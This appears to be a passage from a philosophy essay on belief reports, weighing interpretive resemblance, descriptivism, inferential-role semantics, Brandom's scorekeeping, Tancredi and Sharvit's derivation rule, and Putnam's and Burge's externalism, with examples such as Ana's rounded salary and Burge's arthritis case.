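Sperber and Wilson define interpretive resemblance as the extent to which two representations share implications in a context. An analytic implication follows from a proposition by itself, as "it is cold" follows from "it is freezing cold". A contextual implication follows from a proposition and some background assumptions together, but from neither alone. Suppose someone assumes that winter is cold and that we should stay at home when it is cold. For her, "it is winter" and "it is freezing cold" both imply that it is cold and that we should stay at home. But the two sentences have no implications in common for a gardener who assumes only that there are no flowers in winter and that he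 should heat the greenhouse in freezing weather.

The definition must exclude trivial implications, or everything will resemble everything else. "Either it is winter or it is freezing cold" follows in any context from "It is winter" and also from "It is freezing cold", and we can construct a similar implication for any pair of propositions.

As an example of how the definition applies to loose talk, suppose Ana knows she earns £2,391 a month. Her friend Carl asks what she earns, and she says, "£2,400 a month." Carl earns £1,900, and he assumes that anyone who earns more than £2,000 can afford the flat next to his. The table lists some of the conclusions that follow from Ana's words and from her exact belief, given what Carl assumes.

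| Implication | Follows from "Ana earns £2,400 a month" | Follows from "Ana earns £2,391 a month" |
|---|---|---|
| She earns more than £2,000 a month | yes | yes |
| She earns less than £2,500 a month | yes | yes |
| She earns more than Carl | yes | yes |
| She can afford the flat next to Carl's | yes | yes |
| She earns £28,800 a year | yes | no |
| Her monthly pay is an exact number of hundreds of pounds | yes | no |
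| She earns £28,692 a year | no | yes |

Ana's words have six of the implications on the list, and her belief shares four of them. Those four cover what Carl wanted to know. He should drop the other two, although he can weaken one of them and conclude that she earns about £29,000 a year.

The number four means little in itself, since we could raise it by adding that she earns more than £2,001, more than £2,002 and so on. Sperber and Wilson offer resemblance only as a comparative notion. Carl needs Ana's words and her belief to share the implications he will use.

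Carl also needs a way to tell which implications to drop. Sperber and Wilson think that people look for the greatest effect on their beliefs for the least mental effort, and that a speaker who asks for someone's attention implies that listening will be worth the effort. Wilson and Sperber's *Outline of Relevance Theory* gives the example of Peter, who asks Mary how far Nottingham is from London. She believes that it is 118 miles but says 120. Peter drives at about 60 miles an hour, so he should allow about two hours with either figure, and the round one makes the sum easier. Once he has his answer, he has no reason to wonder whether she meant exactly 120.

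This explanation is plausible for Peter, who has an obvious use for the answer. But it depends on how much a hearer needs to get out of an utterance before he stops interpreting it, and Wilson and Sperber leave open what determines this. Stich had much the same difficulty explaining what determines his weights.

Loose talk also makes the disquotation principle harder to use. Ana is sincere and understands her words, yet Carl would be wrong to remove the quotation marks and conclude that she believes she earns exactly £2,400. A defender of the principle can reply that she would correct herself on reflection. Perhaps she would, but few people do so unless asked for the exact figure. Carl has to decide how literally Ana is speaking before he can infer her belief from what she says.

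### Resemblance and inference

To judge how closely Ana's words resemble her belief, we have to compare what follows from each, so interpretive resemblance depends on inference. Someone who holds the inferential-role account could accept the whole table and add that Ana's state is a belief about £2,391 partly because of its role in inferences like these. Sperber and Wilson instead assume that a thought has a content and work out its implications from that.

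Their measure covers less than an inferential role does, because it considers what follows from a belief but ignores the evidence for it and what the believer does. Someone might infer from the calendar that it is winter, and from the ice on the pond that it is freezing cold. By their measure, the two beliefs still resemble each other if both imply that she should stay at home.

The measure also includes implications that the believer never draws. If Mrs T still believed, near the end of her life, that McKinley was assassinated, her belief implied that he was dead, although she could no longer reach that conclusion. By this measure her belief would have matched everyone else's perfectly. Stich's comparison gives a different result because it depends on her other beliefs and how her states interact. We can use interpretive resemblance to judge how well a sentence fits a belief whose content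 we already know, but not to determine whether Mrs T had the belief.

### Describing a belief without specifying it

In a belief report, the speaker's words represent somebody else's thought. Wilson and Sperber imagine Peter asking what a manifesto promised. Mary answers, "We'll all be rich and happy if we vote for them," though she may well think this is nonsense. If her words need only resemble her own thoughts when she speaks for herself, the same freedom seems natural when she speaks for others. In his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, Sperber attributes a general version of this idea to François Recanati, who holds that true reports of thoughts and utterances essentially resemble what they are about.

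Kent Bach also denies that the content sentence has to match the belief. He rejects what he calls the Specification Assumption, that "S believes that p" is true only if it specifies a proposition that S believes (quoted in Brogaard 2006, *Bach and Chalmers on Belief Reports*). In *Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs?* (2000), Bach argues that reports merely describe beliefs and that whether they are true depends on the context, a view known as descriptivism.

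Kripke's story of Peter and Paderewski shows the appeal of the view that content sentences only describe beliefs. Peter has heard of a musician called Paderewski and believes that Paderewski has musical talent. He has also heard of a politician called Paderewski. Since he thinks that politicians can't be good musicians, he believes that this Paderewski has no musical talent. The two are the same man. If the content sentences specified what Peter believes, he would believe a proposition and its negation. But if they only describe his beliefs, the contradiction may come from our descriptions, which leave out the difference between Peter's two ideas of the man.

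Brogaard sees a further advantage in Bach's view. On Brogaard's reading, "believes" always stands for a relation between two things, but which relation varies with the standards of the conversation. Many philosophers instead deal with cases like Lois Lane's by treating belief as a three-way relation between a believer, a proposition and a way of thinking.

Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, agrees with Bach and says more about what a description leaves out. He borrows Daniel Dennett's image of a row of nine squares, alternately black and white, with some of their dots changed at random. We can call it a bar code, a bar code with 25 per cent noise, or a bar code with a list of every exception, depending on how much detail we need.

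Brons compares the picture to Hanako's belief that John drives a Toyota. The car she has in mind is green, one of its doors has a long scratch, and the floor still has stains from a drive on which John made her sick. In Brons's view, these details don't obscure a tidy belief that was there first. They are part of what she believes, and no sentence could capture them all. He therefore divides a report into two claims:

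∃*b* [D(*x*, *b*) ∧ S(*b*, *c*, *p*)]

In words, the subject *x* has some belief *b*, and *p* is an appropriate description of *b* in the context *c*.

Brons cites as evidence a review of brain research by Markus Kiefer and Friedemann Pulvermüller, who conclude that people's concepts depend on their experience and vary with the situation. This makes it likely that no two people think of John's car in quite the same way. But it doesn't show that the differences belong to the content of their beliefs, if content is what settles whether a belief is true. When John has the floor cleaned, Hanako's belief that he drives a Toyota doesn't become false. Her memory of the stains may help determine which car she is thinking of without being part of what she believes about it.

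Brons needs a rule for when a description of a belief leaves out too much. He proposes that a less specific description is false in a context if the belief has some important property under it but not under a more specific description. The rule works well for Peter. Describing his belief as "Paderewski has musical talent" makes him seem to contradict himself, so we should say he believes that Paderewski the musician has talent.

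Brons's rule works less well for Hanako. Suppose that John sold the green Toyota yesterday and bought a white one. Hanako is justified in believing that he drives a Toyota, and he does, but most philosophers would deny that she knows it. Brons argues that "John drives a green Toyota" and "John drives a Toyota" describe the same belief. If knowledge is justified true belief, this belief would count as knowledge under the second description but not under the first, because it would be false. By his rule, it is therefore false in this context that Hanako believes that John drives a Toyota. That is hard to accept, since she would say that he drives one if asked. It seems more natural to say that she is right about the make and wrong about the colour.

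Brons's separate rule for names has a similar fault. He counts a report as false if a name in it can't correspond to the believer's own idea of the person it names. This explains why "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" sounds false. But it also makes "Lois believes that Superman is a reporter" false, even though that sounded true when a speaker said it while marvelling at the disguise.

### Agreement, error and lies

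The obvious objection to descriptivism is that we use belief reports to decide whether people agree, are mistaken or are lying, and to do this we seem to need to know exactly what they believe.

Brons says that two people share a belief, in a loose sense, when the same description fits a belief each of them holds, given the context. Suppose a payroll clerk believes Ana earns £2,412. For Carl's purposes, Ana and the clerk both believe that she earns £2,400. But the exact figures they believe are different, so their beliefs can't both be true, however Carl describes them. To bring out the disagreement, someone needs a more exact description that gives both figures. The description doesn't have to be complete, because it can leave out everything else that Ana or the clerk associates with the salary.

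An inexact report can make a correct belief look mistaken. Someone who took the report that Ana believes she earns £2,400 at face value, and then looked at her payslip, would conclude that she was wrong by £9, when in fact she is exactly right. The report misleads because "Ana earns £2,400" does not follow from what Ana believes. The report about Hanako and the Toyota doesn't mislead us in this way, because "John drives a Toyota" follows from "John drives a green Toyota". It leaves out the colour, but nothing in it is inaccurate.

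Brons makes this difference hard to see, because he deliberately uses "true" and "appropriate" to mean the same thing when he discusses reports. He compares them to the statement that Paris is 500 kilometres from Stuttgart, which he counts as true when people are discussing aircraft fuel and false when they are planning to drive, since the road journey is about 620 kilometres. Sperber and Wilson would say that Ana gave Carl a false figure but a good answer. Their description seems better to me, because it lets us call an approximate report useful while still refusing to base a judgement of error on it.

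A belief report can be useful even when it is far from anything the subject has thought. Schwarz discusses a case from Kyle Blumberg and Harvey Lederman in which Pete thinks that any six-year-old would find tennis easy to learn. Ann is six, but Pete knows nothing about her in particular. In some conversations, a speaker could still say that Pete believes Ann can easily learn tennis. Blumberg and Lederman suggest that such reports describe what the subject would believe if he had more information. In Sperber and Wilson's terms, the content sentence is a contextual implication of Pete's belief for anyone who knows Ann's age. But if Pete denied ever having had an opinion about Ann, we could hardly use the report to accuse him of lying.

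On Grice's view, a liar secretly breaks the rule of truthfulness and intends the hearer to think she believes what she says. Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, deny that any such rule governs the literal meaning of what people say. They accept that hearers expect what a speaker communicates to inform and not mislead them. This explains why Ana doesn't lie to Carl, although she tells him something she believes is false.

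But suppose she gives the same answer at a bank that she knows lends only to people who earn at least £2,395 a month. The bank will conclude, as she intends, that she qualifies, which follows from her words but not from her belief. To show that she is lying, the bank needs to establish only that she believes she earns less than £2,395. That report doesn't specify her belief, since it leaves out the figure she has in mind, but it must be strictly true. If Ana believed she earned £2,396, the report would be only slightly wrong, but she would merely have rounded the figure up.

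## How can inferential role settle what someone believes?

The bank suspects Ana of lying and has to find out what she believes about her pay, but she has given it only a round number. It could look at how she uses the exact figure. She multiplies £2,391 by twelve when she fills in her tax return, and she would ring the payroll office if £2,412 arrived in her account. Everyone can agree that this is evidence of what she believes. On the inferential-role account, it is also part of what makes her state the belief that she earns £2,391.

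The account combines two claims that we can accept or reject separately. The first is that a state's role makes it a belief. Ben may believe that the bakery is open, hope that it is, or suppose so for the sake of argument. Only the belief leads him to go out for a loaf and gives him reason to expect bread for lunch. The second claim is that the state's role also makes it the belief that the bakery is open rather than the belief that the church is. Jerry Fodor came to accept the first claim and reject the second. He thought that a belief is about bakeries because of a lawful causal connection between it and bakeries.

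According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, the theory covers the contents of desires as well as beliefs. But if Ben both believes and hopes that the bakery is open, the two states have the same content and different roles, so the content can't depend on the whole role of either state. The usual solution is to give roles to the concepts that make up thoughts. Ben's concept of a bakery is connected to his concept of bread whether he believes or hopes that the bakery is open. Hoping that it is open doesn't allow him to conclude that he will get a loaf, but he can conclude that he will get one if it is open.

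### Role as a pattern of causes

In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) says that the meaning of a representation is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. The idea extends the older view that words get their meaning from their use in conversation by also covering what a symbol does inside a brain or a computer. Block traces it to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, and its recent form to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field.

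Some of the relevant transitions begin in perception, as when Ben sees people leave the bakery with loaves and comes to think that it is open. Others lead from one thought to another, as when he concludes that, since the bakery is open, he needn't go to the supermarket. The last kind ends in action, as when his belief and his wish for bread together make him put on his coat. Block also includes transitions that would have happened if Ben had seen or thought something else. The theory needs these because most beliefs are involved in very few actual transitions. For example, Ben has believed for years that the bakery has a back door but has never used that information.

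Harman (1987) holds in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* that a sentence gets its meaning from the thoughts it can express, a thought gets its content from the concepts that make it up, and a concept gets its content from its functional role in a person's psychology. "Nonsolipsistic" means that this role includes relations to things in the world. Ben's concept of a bakery therefore depends partly on his dealings with bakeries, as well as on what happens inside him between perception and action.

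Field, writing in 1977, gave the idea a mathematical form. He described the role of a sentence by how confident someone would be of it given various other things. Two sentences *A* and *B* have the same role for a person if

P(*A* | *C*) = P(*B* | *C*) for every sentence *C*,

where P(*A* | *C*) is the person's confidence in *A* on the supposition that *C* is true. Suppose *C* is "Clark Kent could not lift his typewriter". On that supposition, Lois Lane's confidence that Clark Kent is strong might be 0.02, while her confidence that Superman is strong stays at 0.99. The two sentences therefore have different roles for her, although they are about the same man. The formula captures her two ways of thinking of him without requiring anyone to say what a way of thinking is. But it covers only relations between sentences, and it says nothing about what Lois sees or does.

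*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) gives an example of two beliefs about the same man and the same danger, only one of which reliably leads him to act. Block jumps out of the way if he believes that he himself is in danger of being run over, but he may stay where he is if he believes that Ned Block is in danger, since he might think he is Napoleon. Similarly, a role theorist can identify the belief of the man being attacked by a bear as the kind that makes people protect themselves, whereas Stich needed a special rule for replacing "he" with "I". The role theorist still needs some convention to explain why an observer may report this belief using "he".

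Block also asks how grasping a meaning can have effects. Knowing what "transmogrify" means may win someone a holiday on a quiz show, but meanings seem to be abstract objects, and it is hard to see how an abstract object could help anyone win. A role theorist can answer that grasping a meaning just is having states that cause one another, and cause behaviour, in a certain pattern. This answer also fits Stich's man with the screen in his head. Block distinguishes representations that someone has to read or translate before they mean anything to anybody, such as words on a page, from those in the brain that need no reader. The sentences on an idle screen are of the first kind.

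Mistakes are harder for the causal version to explain. Suppose Ana always gets 12 when she adds 8 and 5. This transition is as much a part of the causal role of her "plus" as the correct ones are. If that role determines what she means, perhaps she means some operation other than addition, for which 12 is the right answer, and has made no mistake. Kripke made this problem famous in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Causal theorists usually reply that only the transitions she would make in good conditions count. They then have to say which conditions are good without defining them as those in which Ana adds correctly.

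### Role as a pattern of commitments

Sellars and Brandom begin with correctness instead. Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we treat what she says as something she can justify and use to justify other claims, rather than merely describing a state she is in. Brandom develops this into a general account of belief in *Making It Explicit* (1994), where to believe something is to be committed to it. Such commitments resemble promises. A woman who has promised to lend her brother £50 has to lend it even if she has forgotten or no longer wants to. Similarly, a man who claims that the bakery is open has to accept that he can buy bread there, whether or not it occurs to him.

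Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it infers nothing from its squawk. It doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured, or take back "That's green". Brandom concludes that the parrot isn't applying a concept. A causal theorist could agree, because the parrot doesn't make those transitions either. The two versions differ over a person who has learned the word but sometimes fails to draw the conclusions she should.

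The inferences Brandom has in mind are mostly material inferences, which are good because of the content of their words and not because of their logical form. An example is the inference from "The bakery is west of the church" to "The church is east of the bakery". Many logicians would say that this inference is incomplete without the premise that if one thing is west of another, the second is east of the first. Sellars and Brandom think that anyone who understands "west" and "east" may make the inference without this premise, which only makes explicit what that person was already entitled to infer. A good argument for their view is that if every inference needed an extra premise to license it, the inference from the enlarged set of premises would need one too, and nobody would ever reach a conclusion. People must therefore be entitled to make some inferences without adding a premise.

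Material inferences can also fail when we learn more. "The lights are on, so the bakery is open" is usually a reasonable inference, but not if we know that the baker comes in on Sundays to clean the ovens.

### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a practice in which each participant keeps score of what everyone, including themselves, is committed and entitled to. Suppose Ben looks out of the window on Sunday morning and says, "The lights are on. The bakery is open." Ana knows about the ovens and tells him that the bakery is shut today. For a moment, Ben accepts this without withdrawing his own claim. The table shows the score as Ana would keep it.

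| Claim | Ben, before Ana speaks | Ben, for a moment afterwards | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights are on in the bakery | committed, entitled | committed, entitled | committed, entitled |
| The bakery is open | committed, entitled | committed, not entitled | not committed |
| Ben can buy a loaf there now | committed, entitled | committed, not entitled | not committed |
| The bakery is shut today | not committed | committed, not entitled | committed, entitled |

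Ben never said that he could buy a loaf, but Ana adds it to his score because it follows from what he did say. At first she counts him as entitled to his claim that the bakery is open, since the lights gave him a decent reason for it. Brandom defines two claims as incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Once Ben has accepted both that the bakery is open and that it is shut, he is entitled to neither until he gives one up. The sensible choice is to withdraw his own claim, because the cleaning explains the lights.

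On this account, when Ana says that Ben believes the bakery is open, she attributes a commitment to him without taking it on herself. This explains how she can use the words "the bakery is open" to describe Ben and still deny that it is. If she says that Ben *knows* the lights are on, she attributes the commitment to him, agrees that he is entitled to it, and takes it on herself. She can't say that he knew the bakery was open, even though he had a reason to think so, because she doesn't share that commitment.

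Ben also keeps a score, which may differ from Ana's, and Brandom does not think anyone keeps an official one. This weakens an advantage that the inferential-role account seemed to have over Stich's. The critics who accused Stich of confusing beliefs with reports of beliefs needed an account of what Ben believes that doesn't depend on who is describing him. The causal version offers one, at least in principle, because Ben's states would interact in the same way no matter who described them. In Brandom's version, Ben's commitments depend on which inferences are good, and each scorekeeper has to judge that for herself.

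The account also seems to give people too many beliefs. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to a great many theorems she has never thought of. Brandom responds by separating the commitments people acknowledge from the others that follow from them, and he notes that "believes" can cover either. The difference matters for predicting behaviour. If Ben hasn't noticed that his other beliefs imply that the bakery is shut, he will still set off with his bag. To predict this, Ana has to know which conclusions he will actually draw, so she needs something like the causal version, even if she can use the normative one to work out what he ought to conclude.

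### Whose terms does the report use?

Brandom illustrates another feature of belief reports with a courtroom scene. A defence lawyer has told the jury that the man who just testified is a trustworthy witness. The prosecutor, who has produced evidence that the man lies compulsively, says that the defence lawyer believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The defence lawyer objects that he doesn't believe that, but believes that the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor replies that this is the man he meant, and that the evidence shows he is a pathological liar.

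The defence lawyer objects as if the report were in his own terms, which would mean that he believes the absurd sentence "A pathological liar is a trustworthy witness". But the prosecutor was using the prosecutor's own terms, and Brandom suggests a clearer wording: "The defence lawyer believes *of* a pathological liar *that* he is a trustworthy witness." The prosecutor attributes the commitment after "that" to the defence lawyer and undertakes the one after "of" himself. If the prosecutor's evidence turns out to be worthless, then he, not the defence lawyer, is mistaken about the witness's character.

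These correspond to what philosophers call *de dicto* ("about what is said") and *de re* reports. On Brandom's account, they are two ways of specifying the same belief, and people need both. Suppose a patient tells his doctor that the white pills make him dizzy, and she tells a colleague, "He believes that his blood-pressure medicine is making him dizzy." The patient may have no idea what the white pills are for. In that case, her report would be a poor guide to what he will say next, but it lets the colleague use what the patient has noticed.

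We can accept this account of reports without accepting that inference determines content. Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, argues that the account provides a new reply to Tyler Burge's argument that what people believe depends partly on their community. But he thinks the reply is unavailable to anyone who also accepts Brandom's inferential theory of meaning and account of scorekeeping.

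### Deriving the content sentence

Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, give precise rules for when a belief report is true, which Brandom doesn't do, and they base those rules on inference. They are responding to a theory that the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962, on which "S believes that *p*" is true if *p* holds in every possible world that fits everything S believes. Since mathematical truths hold in every possible world, Hintikka's theory implies that everybody believes all of them. It also implies that anyone who believes a mathematical falsehood believes everything, because no possible world fits all her beliefs, and so any *p* trivially holds in every world that does.

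Tancredi and Sharvit's example is Mary, who has shown in class that she understands numbers and addition but makes a regular mistake in calculation. She writes on a test that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. She has never heard of real or imaginary numbers. Tancredi and Sharvit think that we can truly report that Mary believes that 2+2 = 7, and also that she believes that 2+2 = 5. We can't truly report that she believes anything about whether *i*^*i* is a real number. (It is: *i* is the square root of −1, and *i*^*i* is about 0.208.)

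Their rule is that a report is true if someone who accepted the subject's beliefs for the sake of argument could derive the content sentence from them, with the help of certain beliefs of her own if necessary. In symbols, "S believes that *p*" is true for a judge *j*, who is usually the speaker or the hearer, if S has some beliefs *b* and *j* has some beliefs *q* such that

*b* ∪ *q* ⊢ *p*, but not *q* ⊢ *p*.

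The sign ⊢ means that what follows it can be derived from what precedes it. The second condition ensures that S's beliefs are needed to derive *p*. Without it, *j* could attribute her own opinions to anybody. Sperber and Wilson's contextual implications are similar, although Tancredi and Sharvit also allow *p* to follow from S's beliefs alone.

| Report about Mary | What Mary contributes | What the attributor contributes | Is it true? |
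|---|---|---|---|
| She believes that 2+2 = 7 | 2+2 = 1+4 and 1+4 = 7 | nothing | yes |
| She believes that 2+2 = 5 | 2+2 = 1+4 | 1+4 = 5 | yes |
| She believes that *i*^*i* is a real number | nothing of use | could derive it without Mary | no |
| She believes that *i*^*i* is an imaginary number | nothing of use | nothing | no |

The first report follows from Mary's beliefs alone, provided that she uses "equals" as everybody else does, so that if one thing equals a second and the second equals a third, the first equals the third. If she didn't reason this way, the report would not follow and would be false. The second report requires the attributor to use "1+4" in the attributor's own sense, in which it is 5, because Mary's 1+4 is 7. In Brandom's wording, Mary believes *of* 5 *that* 2+2 equals it. The first report is more useful to a teacher who wants to know what Mary will write if asked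 for 2+2 as a single number.

Whether a belief report is true can depend heavily on the attributor's own beliefs. Under the rule, it is true that Pete believes Ann can learn tennis because the attributor knows that she is six. The direction of the inference also matters. If John says that no tall man came, we can report that he believes that no attractive tall man came, but not that he believes that no man came. As on Bach's view, the content sentence need not express a belief the subject already has.

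The theory also covers people who use words in odd ways. Hal thinks that a number is prime if it is one less than a cube. He knows that 26 has exactly four factors, but he says it is prime because it is one less than 27. Tancredi and Sharvit think that we can say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he does not believe 26 is *prime*," using the word first in his sense and then in ours. The evidence for this reading is mixed. In a similar case from Davidson, a man calls oranges hippopotamuses. One of the journal's reviewers thought we could report that he believes he has a hippopotamus in the refrigerator only if we signaled, with scare quotes for example, that the word is not ours. Tancredi disagreed, and he and Sharvit found that other speakers were divided too.

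The rule also has less attractive results. Mary believes that 1+4 = 7, and the attributor believes that whatever is true of 1+4 is true of 5. By the reasoning that gave us "Mary believes that 2+2 = 5", the attributor should be able to report that Mary believes that 5 = 7. This is a strange report about a pupil who can count. Tancredi and Sharvit already rely on context to select among the possible readings of a report, and they could say that hardly any context would favour this one. But context would then have to exclude many reports that their rule allows.

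Tancredi and Sharvit restrict what the attributor may contribute. She can use only beliefs of the form "whatever is true of this is true of that" or "everything of this kind is of that kind". In particular, she can't use modus ponens, the inference from "if *p*, then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". An attributor who knows that *i*^*i* is a real number can also accept the conditional "If 1+4 equals 2+2 according to Mary, then *i*^*i* is a real number", because she accepts its second half. Mary's test answer supplies the first half, so modus ponens would let the attributor report that Mary believes that *i*^*i* is a real number. The second condition in the rule wouldn't prevent this, because Mary's belief has played a part. Tancredi and Sharvit admit that their only argument for the restriction is that the theory gets the facts wrong without it. They say it is an open question why some good inferences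 support belief reports and others don't.

Tancredi and Sharvit use inference for a different purpose from the other theories in this section. They assume that Mary believes that 2+2 = 1+4 and ask what else we can truly say she believes. They do not try to explain what makes her state a belief about addition, so someone like Fodor, who thinks that content comes from causal connections with the world, could accept their account of belief reports.

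### Which inferences count?

Some of a belief's effects have nothing to do with its content. In the 1998 version of his encyclopedia entry, Block suggests that happy thoughts might strengthen a person's immune system. He therefore defines a conceptual role as a functional role minus its non-semantic causes and effects. This is the right thing to subtract, but we first have to know which effects are non-semantic. Suppose Ben's belief that the bakery is open makes him feel hungry, think of his grandmother, and conclude that he can buy rye bread. Only the last looks like an inference, and even there it isn't obvious that his belief would have had a different content if he had thought the bakery sold only white bread.

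The counterfactual transitions raise the same difficulty. If we include the inferences Mrs T would have drawn with her memory restored, then her belief about McKinley kept its role, and the theory conflicts with what nearly everyone says about her. If we leave them out, we must explain why we still include what Ben would conclude if he saw the shutters down.

One response is to include every inference, which leads to holism, the view that the content of a belief depends on all or very many of the believer's other beliefs. Another is to include only the inferences that anyone who understands the words must accept. On this view, nobody can believe that there is a vixen in the garden unless she is willing to infer that there is a female fox in the garden, but she need not hold any particular view about whether vixens eat hedgehogs. Quine doubted that there was a principled way to separate the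 meaning of a word from general knowledge about the thing, though "vixen" at least seems to be a clear case.

### Experts who refuse the inference

Timothy Williamson (2007) argues that even the clear cases fail, such as the claim that whoever understands "Every vixen is a female fox" must assent to it. He imagines Peter, a native speaker of English who thinks that "every F is a G" can be true only if there are some Fs, and who believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Peter therefore denies that every vixen is a female fox, and even that every vixen is a vixen. Williamson's second character, Stephen, holds that when a vague term has a borderline case, a sentence applying the term to that case is neither true nor false. He thinks that some animals are borderline vixens, so he won't assent to the generalisation either. Both men learned the words in the usual way and can discuss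 foxes with anyone. Their theories are strange, but it would be odd to say that they don't understand "vixen" or "every".

Williamson also uses the real example of Vann McGee, a logician who has argued that modus ponens sometimes fails. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no good reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson, since it would almost certainly have been Carter. Many logicians reject McGee's argument, but nobody thinks he has failed to understand "if".

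The simplest reply is that Williamson attacks an unnecessarily strong claim. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes his target as a strict link between understanding and assent, and treats this as one way among others of connecting the two. Peter still infers that an animal is a fox when someone asks him to imagine that it is a vixen. McGee presumably uses modus ponens routinely and rejects it only for certain complicated conditionals, unlike Stich's Dave⁸, who can't use it even to decide whether to take an umbrella. An inferential-role theorist can require that someone draw most of the usual inferences without requiring any particular one. This seems right about Peter and McGee, but the theory then no longer gives a definite answer about how many inferences are enough. Stich had the same kind of problem in saying how similar two beliefs have to be.

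*How to Use a Concept You Reject* (McCullagh 2011) sets out a different reply available to Brandom. His account concerns the inferences a speaker is obliged or permitted to make, and he has always accepted that people may not be disposed to make them. Peter can therefore be committed to the claim that every vixen is a female fox while sincerely denying it. Williamson grants that this is Brandom's position but finds it unsatisfying overall.

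The reply also fails to deal with another of Williamson's examples, which McCullagh considers more important. "Boche" is an old term of abuse for Germans. Michael Dummett proposed that speakers apply it to someone because he is German and infer from it that he is barbarous and unusually prone to cruelty. Brandom uses the word to show how a concept can contain a bad inference. A decent person can't say that there are no Boche, since that would mean there are no Germans, and she can't say that there are some but that they aren't cruel. She can only refuse to use the concept. Paul Boghossian went further and claimed that someone has the concept only if they are willing to make both inferences. Williamson replied that he and Boghossian were themselves counterexamples. They find the word offensive because they understand it, and neither of them would make the inferences. Requiring only that they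 be obliged to make the inferences doesn't help, because they don't accept that obligation.

Daniel Whiting suggests that "Boche" simply means "German", so that anyone who can think about Germans has the concept. McCullagh objects that inferential-role theorists would then have to give up what they had said about one of their favourite examples. His own solution distinguishes between using a concept directly, as when someone judges that Klaus is a Boche, and using it to report what somebody thinks or says, as when we say that John believes that Klaus is a Boche. Williamson's examples of understanding are all of the second kind, and he doesn't claim that people who reject the inferences use the concept directly in their own judgements. McCullagh therefore suggests that accepting the inferences is required only for using the concept directly.

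This fits Brandom's account of reports well. To say what John believes, we have to know what he is committed to, but we don't have to share that commitment. It also suggests a difficulty for the resemblance account. Someone who refuses to use the word "Boche" has no belief that she would express by saying "Klaus is a Boche". To compare John's belief with one of her own, she therefore has to imagine being a person who thinks in those terms.

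McCullagh argues that Davidson's theory doesn't avoid the problem, even though on that theory the attributor merely utters some words and points to them with "that". The words can convey what John thinks only if the attributor utters them with the right meaning, and for that she needs the concept. He accepts that his own solution surprisingly implies that someone could think that John thinks that Klaus is a Boche without being able to think that Klaus is a Boche. But he argues that there is little evidence for the general principle this violates, that someone who can think a thought can also think any of its parts.

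McCullagh's distinction does not help with Peter, who uses the concept of a vixen directly when he says there are no vixens. If Peter's beliefs are nevertheless about vixens, an inferential-role theorist has to explain this by the other inferences Peter still makes, or by the standards of the people he learned the word from.

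## Which links to objects and communities does a belief report require?

If Peter's beliefs are about vixens because of the people who taught him the word "vixen", something outside his head helps determine what he believes. Ben's belief may be about a particular bakery because he buys his bread there. A belief's ties to objects, to its causal history and to a community's use of words make up its relational role.

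A person's inferences alone don't seem to determine what their belief is about. In Stich's example, Tom and Dick make the same inferences about "Ike" but have different politicians in mind. Considering more inferences would not distinguish two people's beliefs if they shared all of those inferences too.

### Water and arthritis

Hilary Putnam made the point with a whole planet in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which people there call "water", is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, Oscar on Earth has an exact double on Twin Earth. (We have to ignore the water in Oscar's own body.) Applied to belief, the argument goes like this:

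1. Oscar and his double are alike inside, and they are disposed to make the same inferences with the word "water".
2. Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. If both men looked at a glass of XYZ and thought "That is water", Oscar would be wrong and his double would be right.
3. If the same glass makes one belief false and the other true, the two beliefs differ in content.
4. So what is inside a person does not settle the content of all his beliefs.

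The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Perhaps "water" in 1750 meant any clear liquid that people could drink and wash in, and chemists narrowed it later. Putnam would reply that speakers already meant the kind of stuff in their own rivers, whatever it turned out to be. His reply seems right about at least some words, since people knew long before modern chemistry that a metal could pass for gold without being gold.

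Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, keeps the liquids the same and changes only how other people use a word. He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom of it, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. The man also fears that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he is surprised, but he drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

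Burge next imagines the man living the same life in a different community. He has the same diseases and pains, hears and speaks the same sounds at the same times, and is just as ready to agree that "arthritis can occur in the thigh". But in this community, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh.

Burge finally argues that in the second community the man has no beliefs about arthritis. None of his words means arthritis, and the word "arthritis" there doesn't apply to the same ailments as ours, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the notion. The man therefore believes different things in the two communities, although nothing about him, considered on his own, is different. Burge adds that the man could have died as he first told the doctor of his fear, so the doctor's correction can't explain the difference.

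Putnam summed up his view by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this makes it sound as if only the twins' surroundings differ. Burge holds that their thoughts differ too, and that these thoughts are in their heads even though we classify them partly by what is outside.

The argument depends on taking the first report at face value. A critic could say that the man has a private concept that covers aches in the limbs as well as the joints, and that he rightly believes he has a condition of that kind in his thigh. But then the doctor has not contradicted him, and he has no reason to drop his fear rather than reword it. The critic can reply that the man does little more than reword it, since he still wants to know what is wrong with his thigh. The man's other beliefs are harder for the critic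 to explain. If his concept is private, he doesn't believe that he has had arthritis for years, but nobody would withdraw the report that he does because of one odd idea about thighs.

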